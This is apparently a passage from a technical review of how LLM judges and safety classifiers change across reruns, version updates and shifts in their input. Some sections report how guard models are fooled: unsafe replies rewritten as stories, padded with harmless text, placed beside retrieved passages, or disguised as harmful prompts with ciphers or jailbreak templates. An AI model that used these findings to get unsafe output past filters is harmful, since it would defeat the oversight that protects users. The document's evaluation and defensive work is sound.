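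No choice of weights removes the need for assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove that two problems can look identical in the available data even though reweighting greatly helps in one and does serious harm in the other. Their result concerns training a classifier, but the same difficulty applies to testing one, because you can't tell which problem you have from labelled old replies and unlabelled new ones. You could tell with labels on some of the new replies, which usually come from a small live sample.

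### Conversations with several turns

So far each test item has been one prompt and one reply. In a conversation, the chatbot's replies affect what the customer types next, so small differences add up. Suppose that, given the same history, the new model's next reply has a distance of at most 0.05 from the old model's, and customers react in the same way. One can then pair old and new conversations so that they stay identical through each turn with a probability of at least 95%. After ten turns they are still identical with a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the distance between whole conversations can reach 0.40. After twenty turns it can reach 0.64. Importance weights also multiply across turns, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations to future work.

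The customer's recorded messages also become outdated when the chatbot changes. Suppose the March chatbot asked for an order number and the customer typed one in. If the October chatbot offers a refund straight away, the customer's saved second message answers a question that nobody asked. The new model will still reply to that message, but in a conversation that wouldn't have happened. Generating each new reply from the saved history keeps the conversation coherent, but the new model then always continues a conversation that the old model steered, so the test can't show where the new model would have led the customer by itself. Razeghi makes the general point that earlier answers shape how a model interprets later messages, and that treating a dialogue as separate prompts and replies hides these connections. A filter that reads the whole conversation before giving a verdict is affected by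 changes to both the reply and its context.

Theory does not determine how large any of these changes are in practice. The 40% in the two-style example and the 5% per turn are made up. The bound would be correct whether a supplier's update altered one unsafe reply in a hundred or nearly all of them. The shop could keep using its March figure with little worry at a distance of 0.01, but the figure would be almost useless at 0.9.

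## Experiments in which the judge is rerun or replaced

A verdict saved in March can differ from today's because the same model answers differently when rerun or because a different version has replaced it. Both effects add to $d$, the share of saved unsafe replies on which today's filter disagrees with the saved verdict. In 2026 several researchers measured these effects by running judges repeatedly on a fixed set of texts. Most of these judges assess quality, by picking the better of two answers or giving a grade, so the results apply only partly to a safety filter.

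### The same judge, run again

Evaluators usually try to keep a judge's verdicts stable by pinning its version and setting the temperature to 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how well this works by running four judges ten times each on the same saved answers. Ten candidate models had answered prompts from public benchmarks, including Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. For each prompt in those two, the judge compared a candidate's answer with one from a fixed reference model and chose A, B or a tie. All four judges ran at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. Ayyagari requested them by their general names, without dated identifiers, but each judge's server-reported version stayed the same throughout.

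Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs. The flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the judge gave different verdicts on the same comparison, averaged over all comparisons.

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run not completed |

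At the Arena-Hard rates, a fresh run of Gemini 2.5 Pro would disagree with about ten of 200 saved verdicts, and a fresh run of Claude Haiku 4.5 would disagree with fewer than one. Judges on the same platform can differ this much, so a team can't know how often its own judge's verdicts will change without rerunning it.

The flips are also concentrated in a small share of the comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, and half of these comparisons split 7 to 3 or closer. If a judge gives one verdict 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, engineers who save a single run have a 30% chance of recording the less common verdict. Every replay will then return that verdict, with no sign that the judge's verdicts vary.

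Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause of the flips. Earlier work points to rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing. The true flip rates may also be higher, because the platform could have answered some repeated requests from a cache. In a pilot where Gemini wrote a free-text explanation before its verdict, about 24% of its responses contained no readable verdict because the explanation had used up the allowed length. Ayyagari attributes this to an unusually small reasoning budget, and a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. A safety team would still want to know how its parser treats responses without a readable verdict.

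Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found much more instability with a judge pinned to a dated version. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's saved answers to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. With the default instructions and a temperature of 0, three runs on the same day gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. These scores differed by at most 1.2 points, but from one run to another the verdict changed between a win, a tie and a loss on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

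This figure may be so much higher than Ayyagari's partly because Yorke chose two nearly evenly matched models, which makes many of the comparisons close. Each outcome also combines two calls to the judge, with the answers in opposite orders, so it has two chances to change. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts.

The output format may matter most. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning before the verdict, between 17.7% and 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun. When it returned only a label, between 2.0% and 7.0% changed, depending on the other instructions. Some of the label-only prompts also dropped other instructions, so Yorke doesn't attribute the whole difference to the missing explanation. A more repeatable judge isn't necessarily more accurate. With the default criteria, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% when the judge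 returned only a label, and there were no human labels to show which set of verdicts was better.

These reruns help measure the effect of a deliberate change. When Yorke rewrote the criteria to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. But unchanged reruns of the two set-ups already differed on about 20% of prompts, so the new criteria account for only 6.7 percentage points. The overall score fell by half a point. An engineer who compared outcomes without the reruns would overestimate the effect of the new instructions, and one who looked only at the overall score would probably miss it.

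Ayyagari made a similar comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6. On Arena-Hard, the two judges ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of candidates in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.78. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Reruns of the same version had average taus of 0.90 and 0.92, but the noisiest judge's worst pair of runs had a tau of 0.69. The new version changed the ranking more than a typical rerun did, but less than the worst one. The change in grades was clearer. On MT-Bench, where the judge marks each answer out of 10, the average for the same answers fell from 8.33 to 7.64.

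### Three ways a new version can differ

A lower average score could mean that the new judge marks everything down equally or that it applies different criteria. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tried to distinguish these cases. They used three pairs of open-weight judges, each fixed by the hash of its weights so that no provider could change a model during the study. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had already rated soundness and identified flaws. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and called the other 300 the pool. Zhang and Yang wrote down the prompts and analysis for each main stage before collecting its verdicts. They made 14,882 calls, including those for later tests.

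They describe the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to a text $x$ as

$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v^{\top}z(x)+b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ is an offset added to every total, and $g_v$ converts the total into the final score. A new version can change any of the three, and each change needs a different repair.

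- **Origin.** If only $b_v$ changes, every text moves in the same direction and the order stays the same. The team can calibrate, which means using a sample of texts to work out how old scores convert to new ones.
- **Order.** If $w_v$ changes, some texts overtake others. Suppose a novel but careless proposal and a dull but careful one both used to get a 6, and the new judge gives them a 5 and a 7. No conversion table can turn a 6 into both, so the team has to rescore everything or keep the old judge.
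- **Resolution.** If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, almost every text gets the same score. Calibrating a constant achieves nothing, and the team shouldn't use the new judge in that set-up.

The three pairs behaved quite differently. The table shows shifts in standard deviations of the scores, and the second-to-last column gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed when the judge did.

| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Change in top 30% | Main failure |
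|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | Order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | Resolution |

Zhang and Yang tested a common belief that newer judges are stricter, and two of the three pairs contradict it. Gemma's average shift was small because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the pool and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Calibration can correct Qwen's average, but it doesn't recover the verdict on a particular proposal. Even though Qwen was the simplest case, a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

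The Mistral pair is the most worrying. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, and the gap between its average scores for clean and flawed anchors fell to 0.24 standard deviations, from 0.73 for version 3.1. The new version still wrote an explanation specific to each proposal, in the expected format, so an engineer who read a few would have noticed nothing wrong. When asked only to list defects, it still found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. The fault was in how it turned its assessment into a score. Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the same instructions restored part of the spread in scores, so the failure depended on both the model and the prompt.

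The figures for the top 30% need some caution. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, and Mistral-Small 3.1 was especially unreliable even before the update, with a tau of only 0.34 between two runs' rankings of the pool. After subtracting the average change between reruns, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of turnover to the new version for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Total turnover is 37% to 59% in the main table but 34% to 52% in an appendix. The new Mistral judge tied 86% of the pairs of proposals, so the Mistral figure probably depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

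Zhang and Yang tested whether the newer versions judged differently because they had more information about the subject of each proposal. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 standard deviations on average, with an interval that included zero, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much. The facts covered few of the flaws that mattered, so a list written by experts might work better. Still, adding background to the prompt doesn't look like a reliable way to restore the old verdicts.

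### The audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose running a small test on human-rated anchors before a new judge scores anything important. It takes about 200 calls and asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the scores have the same value, or is the gap between clean and flawed anchors below 0.30 standard deviations? If so, don't deploy the new judge.
2. Do the old and new versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a rerun? If so, rescore the texts or keep the old judge.
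3. Do more than 10% of the anchors end up on the other side of the acceptance threshold? If so, calibrate.

The order matters because calibration would appear to work on a judge that has lost its resolution. When nearly all the new scores are the same, old scores are easy to convert accurately into new ones.

The researchers chose these thresholds by convention and wrote them up as a protocol after seeing data from the three pairs, so catching those failures isn't independent evidence that the audit works. They then tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the accept-or-reject decisions changed, which led to calibration. On 220 proposals from the pool, 32.7% of the decisions differed before calibration and 19.1% after. Calibration therefore helped, but the audit had badly underestimated how many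 decisions would change. In the second pair, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, the new judge was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and the audit again led to calibration. Zhang and Yang didn't check that result on a larger set.

For the commercial pairs, the researchers fixed thresholds for the first and third questions but not the second. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed on the ranking of the anchors with a tau of 0.85, while reruns of each version agreed at 0.89 and 0.92. Taken literally, the second question would therefore have led to rescoring rather than calibration. The same is true of Qwen, which the researchers treat mainly as a change of origin. The audit is more convincing as a way to catch a collapsed judge or a moved threshold than as a way to separate changes of origin from changes of order.

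The choice of anchors matters more than their number. For the Qwen and Gemma pairs, 16 to 24 anchors with a fixed mix of clean, flawed and ordinary proposals reproduced the full diagnosis at least 94% of the time. When the researchers drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws had either no clean proposals or no flawed ones, so the gap between the two couldn't be calculated. That gap was also unreliable for Mistral, falling below the limit in only 51% of resamples. Counting how many scores were identical detected the failure much more clearly.

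### When a rating becomes a yes or a no

A safety filter usually either blocks a reply or lets it through. Peer review is similar, since a rating above some threshold counts in favour of acceptance. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked 20 commercial models to review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the decisions came out. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as favouring acceptance.

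Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 put 10% there. Ninety-five papers moved off the accept side and none moved onto it. For 60 papers, the share on the accept side fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and again no paper moved onto it. Guo had registered this test before collecting the reviews.

When the four models reviewed a main sample of 24 papers again, the verdict changed for 1 paper with each Opus version, 5 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Five changes is not negligible, but two went up and three went down. The changes between versions all went in one direction, which randomness can't plausibly explain.

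This looks mostly like a uniform shift in scores. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, but their percentiles for the papers had a rank correlation of 0.73. Reruns of a single version reached 0.87 and 0.94, so the two versions also ranked some papers differently. The models still disagreed when told to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of submissions, with Opus 4.6 accepting 92% of the main sample and Opus 5.5 accepting 12%.

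Guo also investigated which part of the review had changed. After removing the scores from the written critiques of 79 papers, Guo had each Opus version rate both its own critiques and the other's, without the papers. The fall of 51 points on these papers then splits into three parts:

$$-51 = -35 + 14 - 30$$

Replacing the old critiques with the new ones lowered the accept share by 35 points. Given the same critique, Opus 5.5's accept share was 14 points higher than Opus 4.6's. The remaining 30 points arise because Opus 4.6 was far more favourable in its full reviews than when it rated its own critiques alone, while Opus 5.5 was only a little more favourable. When the scorer could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 was stricter than Opus 4.6. For a recorded test, having today's version score a judge's saved reasons therefore isn't a good substitute for rerunning the whole judge, because it misses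 the change in what the judge writes and can get the direction of the change in scoring wrong.

Guo compared 11 pairs of consecutive generations. The newer model's accept share was 25 to 71 points lower in six pairs and differed by no more than 12 points in the other five. About 30% of the human reviews of these papers were on the accept side, which is between the old and new models' shares. The study doesn't yet show which version is closer to the conference's decisions, but Guo planned to test the models against them when they came out on 16 December 2026.

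### What the essay audit refuted

Before using 12 judges to grade student essays, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, wrote down a set of hypotheses, including one called "silent drift". It predicted that a new version of a judge would change in severity, meaning how harshly it marks overall, while its agreement with human graders stayed the same. The paper lists this hypothesis as refuted, but that does not rule out other forms of judge drift.

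In Sunkavalli's experiment, each judge marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the panel of judges included five version changes. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. Sunkavalli counted agreement as unchanged only if the data could rule out a change of 0.02 or more.

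| Version change | Change in average mark | Change in kappa (90% interval) | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
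| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five updates changed severity by more than chance could explain, so Sunkavalli confirmed the drift. The hypothesis that the drift would be "silent" failed because agreement also changed, clearly so in four of the five cases. However, the Llama result is inconclusive, and the Opus interval missed the limit for "unchanged" by only 0.001.

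Whether a team notices drift also depends on what it monitors. The correlations in the last column of the table barely change, because a shift that affects every essay equally doesn't change a correlation. Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, but its correlation with the human marks rose slightly. A team that tracked only the correlation would have taken this for a small improvement. Ayyagari's MT-Bench averages moved in the same direction for the same two versions on a different task.

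The audit provides little evidence about another kind of silent drift, in which a provider changes a model without changing its name. To check for this, Sunkavalli had every judge mark 12 fixed essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at a day boundary and at the end. The check found that Sonnet 4 had stopped responding because the provider had withdrawn it from accounts like Sunkavalli's. Sunkavalli reports no unexplained shift in marks, but three checks within one period of data collection are weak evidence about drift over months.

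After seeing the main results, Sunkavalli also tested remedies. Re-marking 20 fixed essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, though the 19-point Opus shift needed about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed the 133-point drop almost exactly on average, but it did not make individual decisions safe. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite initially wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Correcting an overly strict safety filter in the same way could therefore let many more unsafe replies through.

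### What carries over to safety labels

There is much less evidence of this kind about safety judges. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, three jailbreak benchmarks from 2024, established the practice of checking an automatic safety judge against human labels. These checks measure a judge's accuracy at the time, but not how repeatable its verdicts are or what its successor will do. A newer study by Xinran Zhang, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varies the judge's design and measures how much the verdicts change. Yorke points out that the study didn't rerun an unchanged judge for comparison, so some of the reported change could be random. Messing's comparison of judges on AILuminate comes closest to a replacement experiment on safety data, but it compared different models rather than successive versions of the same one.

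The rerun percentages from quality judging probably don't apply directly to safety classifiers. A filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has no ties, which were involved in most of Yorke's changes. Many replies are also plainly safe or plainly unsafe, whereas Yorke chose two models that were hard to separate. A classifier such as Llama Guard returns a short label, and short labels were the more repeatable format in Yorke's experiment. Randomness may even disappear when a team runs the model on its own machines. Yorke cites work by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) in which open-weight judges running locally at temperature 0 showed no variation. But attackers look for replies that are hard for a filter to classify, and these studies don't measure how often a safety judge's verdict changes on those.

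Errors that cancel out are much less reassuring for safety than for a leaderboard. If a judge wrongly takes a win from a model on one prompt and wrongly gives it one on another, the model's ranking may not change, but a filter that misses a dangerous reply doesn't make up for it by blocking a harmless one. The numbers are also smaller. The shop's file has 40 unsafe replies, of which the March filter missed 6. If a rerun changed 5% of those 40 verdicts, or two replies, the measured miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20% without any change of version.

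The three failure classes do carry over, although labels reveal less than scores. Suppose the shop re-scores its 200 replies, and today's filter flags 30 where the March filter flagged 42. The engineers should look at which verdicts changed, because the same total can arise in different ways:

- If the new filter dropped 12 flags and added none, it has probably become more lenient overall, as in a change of origin. Guo's papers showed this one-way pattern, in the stricter direction.
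- If it dropped 22 flags and added 10, it disagrees about which replies are worse. Moving the threshold can't restore the old verdicts.

A complete loss of resolution would be easier to spot, since the filter would give nearly every reply the same label. If the filter returns only a label, though, the engineers have no score to calibrate. They would have to change the prompt, go back to the old version or accept the new behaviour and measure it against human labels. They should also run today's filter twice before reading much into a few changed verdicts. (Deciding whether an alarm comes from the judge or from the system it judges takes further statistical work.)

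Evidence from another task can't replace this test. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly all of Zhang and Yang's proposals the same score, but it separated correct code from buggy code in a set of 48 pieces. Its failure depended on the task and even on the wording of the prompt. A judge that works well on essays or code could similarly fail at applying a safety policy.

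## Experiments in which the classifier meets changed inputs or outputs

When a supplier updates the chatbot's model, the shop's filter stays the same but has to read different text. Researchers can imitate this by keeping a classifier fixed and changing its input. The total-variation bound gives the worst case, in which the classifier gets everything new wrong. Real classifiers do better, though some lose a lot of accuracy after changes a human reader would hardly notice.

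### The same replies in a different style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of replies but not their content. They took 100 human-labelled replies from JailbreakBench, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one three times, as a bullet list, a news report and a story. An annotator who hadn't seen the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewritten replies. A classifier that responds only to content should therefore have given the same verdicts as before.

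| Classifier | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, news | Miss rate, story | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The earlier two-style example assumed that a new style would raise the miss rate from 5% to 30%. Here the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier rose from 12% to 36% on the same material. Bullet points made almost no difference to any of the four classifiers. Three classifiers flagged fewer stories, both safe and unsafe, so their false-alarm rates fell as their miss rates rose. A lower threshold might catch some of the unsafe replies they missed. Llama Guard 3 showed the opposite pattern. There were only 50 unsafe replies, so each one accounts for 2 percentage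 points of the miss rate, and WildGuard's rise comes from only five replies.

Eiras and colleagues also put harmless answers before and after each reply, without removing anything harmful. WildGuard, the most accurate classifier on the originals, then missed all 50 unsafe replies, while Llama Guard 3 missed 28% and HarmBench's classifier missed 12%. A long enough harmless ending raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 94%. An ordinary model update is unlikely to produce replies like these, but an attacker who can steer the chatbot's wording might.

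A filter's input can also change when the reply doesn't. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for relevant documents and add them to the customer's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) collected eight models' replies to 6,795 harmful questions and ran five classifiers on each reply twice, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The verdict changed for 8.4% of replies on average, and for between 5% and 15% depending on the classifier. The researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% went from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Randomly chosen passages did nearly as much damage as relevant ones.

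Some of those changes may be noise, because some models give varying results even at a temperature of 0. A team should still check what its file contains. If the file holds only questions and replies, but the live filter also receives retrieved documents, even re-scoring tests the filter on an input it never gets in live use.

### Replies from a different model

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, split a set of HarmBench replies to jailbreak attempts by the model that wrote each reply. They scored nine classifiers on each of ten such subsets using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of unsafe replies that it flags.

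| Classifier | Replies by Llama 2 | Replies by Koala | Replies by Starling | Replies by Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 | 74.6 | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 31.2 | 69.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 81.6 | 92.5 | 94.5 |

The differences along each row make the problem look worse than it is, because F1 depends on how common unsafe replies are. A classifier that misses 10% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones gets an F1 of 90 if half the replies are unsafe, but 64 if one in ten is. Llama 2 probably produced unsafe replies to fewer attacks than Zephyr did, which would lower every classifier's F1 on Llama 2's replies.

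Comparing classifiers within a column avoids this difficulty, because they all read the same replies. Llama Guard beats Aegis-Guard on Koala's replies by about 5 points and loses to it on Zephyr's by about 17. A team that chose a classifier using one chatbot's saved replies could therefore have the wrong one after switching chatbots. (Values such as 100 and 33.3 elsewhere in the results suggest that some subsets are small, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single cell.)

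Liu and colleagues suspect that classifiers do worse on replies unlike those they were trained on, but the evidence is mixed. Aegis-Guard was trained on replies from Mistral and does best on replies from models built from Mistral, such as Zephyr. But most of the other classifiers also do well on Zephyr's replies, and Llama Guard, which was trained on replies from Llama models, does worst on replies from Llama 2.

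When the team replaced every reply with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. A filter whose verdict depends heavily on the prompt may look stable when the chatbot's replies change, because the replies affect its verdict less.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results with newer target models. The researchers attacked four open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and people labelled 6,642 of the replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four established classifiers often scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

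The data don't fully support the title, though. To save labelling effort, the researchers labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and any unsafe replies that the other judge had missed. The results therefore cover hard cases and don't provide a miss rate for ordinary traffic. They are better evidence that accuracy depends on which model wrote the reply.

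The replies in standard benchmarks are fairly old. *YuFeng-XGuard* (January 2026) introduces a new classifier and reports its scores on replies from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, among others. Liu and colleagues had used all three datasets by October 2024, so those replies were at least 15 months old when the classifier came out. The ten models that produced the HarmBench replies all date from 2023.

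Researchers have run older classifiers on newer kinds of output. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 classifiers on the output of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The average F1 was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final replies and 66.3 on the reasoning. The original Llama Guard was among those that struggled with the reasoning. These averages can't isolate the effect of age. Isolating it would require older models' replies to the same prompts, with a similar share of unsafe replies in both sets.

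*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) comes closer to that design, but its judges grade answers for correctness, not safety. Judges trained on answers from weaker, older models lost accuracy on answers from stronger, newer ones. On a set of mathematics problems, they lost more accuracy than judges trained on new answers and tested on old ones. If safety classifiers behave the same way, which the mathematics results don't guarantee, a file of old replies would be an easier test than new replies.

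### Test sets unlike the training data

A classifier's developers usually hold back some of their data from training and report the classifier's score on it. Because this data resembles the training data, the score can be high even if the classifier would do badly elsewhere. One example comes from PAN, a yearly set of competitions in text analysis. A 2026 task asked teams to decide whether a model's reasoning in response to a query was safe. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, trained a model called XLM-RoBERTa. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, out of 1) was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the competition's test set.

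The training texts were in one language and 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages. In a sister task on spotting AI-written text, Condrey shows how such a change between training and test data disables a classifier. A "Final Answer" marker typical of the model DeepSeek-R1 appeared in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts, so a classifier that relied on the marker had no signal left to use.

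Condrey argues that choosing models by validation score actively selects the wrong ones, and writes that the best model in validation did worst on the test. His own results contradict the second claim, since two other systems did worse on the test, scoring 0.362 and 0.350. Validation scores were still too high, as every trained system he lists scored at least 0.14 lower on the test. He did better by splitting the task into two questions that depend less on length and language. Claude Sonnet decided whether the query was harmful, and a set of patterns in 22 languages looked for a refusal. This method scored 0.640, and a combined version scored 0.660 and took third place.

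Testing on familiar prompts can also inflate a classifier's score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten classifiers on public and newly written prompts. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 85.3% on the full test set and 33.8% on the prompts that didn't come from public datasets. The classifier may have seen the public prompts, or similar ones, in training, or the new prompts may have been harder.

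A team can deliberately make a recorded test set differ from the classifier's training data. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for low-compute ways to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and disguised some with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates. For the test, they produced about 4,000 harmful prompts from a fixed list of dangerous questions, using some disguises from training and some that were absent from it. They added 2,500 prompts that human red-teamers had used to get harmful replies from other models.

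This wider set changed which classifiers looked good. A classifier made by retraining only the last layer of a large model did slightly better on it than a separate model a quarter of the large model's size. Such partly retrained classifiers matched some fully trained ones on the wider set, but had looked clearly worse than them on ordinary validation data. Developers who relied on validation alone would probably have rejected the partly retrained ones.

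The set still has the limits of recorded data. All 4,000 transformed prompts come from one list of questions, so they carry less information than 4,000 independent prompts. The red-teamers were attacking Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing about the new classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the ranking could change under direct attack. Their classifiers read only prompts, so the study doesn't test what happens when the target model's replies change.

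### Noise in the numbers a classifier reads

Some classifiers that need little compute work from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. If the supplier updates the language model, the embedding of the same text can change. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from small Qwen models, froze it, and altered the embeddings of the test comments.

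They measured the damage with ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(\text{score}_{\text{toxic}}>\text{score}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

A perfect classifier has a ROC-AUC of 100% and guessing has one of 50%, whatever threshold the application uses. A disturbance of 0.02 reduced ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, while disturbances below 0.01 reduced it by less than 5%.

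The classifier's confidence scores also gave little sign of a problem. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. At 90% confidence, the classifier was right 56% of the time. A team that watched average confidence might have attributed the drop to a harder batch of comments.

Sahoo and colleagues describe a disturbance of 0.02 as a turn of about 1° in the embedding, which makes the collapse sound astonishing. Their formula for random noise gives a much bigger turn. They scale each embedding to length 1, so each of its 896 numbers has a typical size of 1/√896, or about 0.033. Adding independent noise of 0.02 to every number produces a disturbance of total length

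$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.6$$

That is 60% of the embedding's own length and turns it by about 31°.

They report a similar collapse when they add the same small vector to every embedding. This result is harder to explain, because the shift should raise or lower all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order, and so the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for a model update. An update may rearrange the information in an embedding so that a retrained classifier could still use it, but independent noise destroys that information. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that they don't know how large real changes are. The experiment is best read as a warning about confidence scores, and a team can't use it to predict how the next Qwen release will affect its classifier.

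### Looking for the loss without new labels

Having people label new replies would reveal a drop in accuracy, but it is slow and expensive, so several researchers have tried to detect problems from the classifier's own output. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) uses a monitor that compares the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at that point is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap passes a threshold set on streams without any shift.

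Leong tested four classifiers with five kinds of shift in 800 runs. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the alarm came on average about 40 items after the shift began. On mixed traffic resembling real use, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the threshold.

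Leong makes clear that these numbers are weak evidence about accuracy. The reference texts were harmless and the shifted ones were mostly harmful prompts, so a classifier that worked perfectly would also have produced different scores and set off the alarm. It is more dangerous if a new model writes unsafe replies that the filter scores like safe ones, because the scores barely change. The scores can also fail to reveal a policy change, since only the correct labels change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example from survey data in which standard monitors missed a change in how one answer depended on another.

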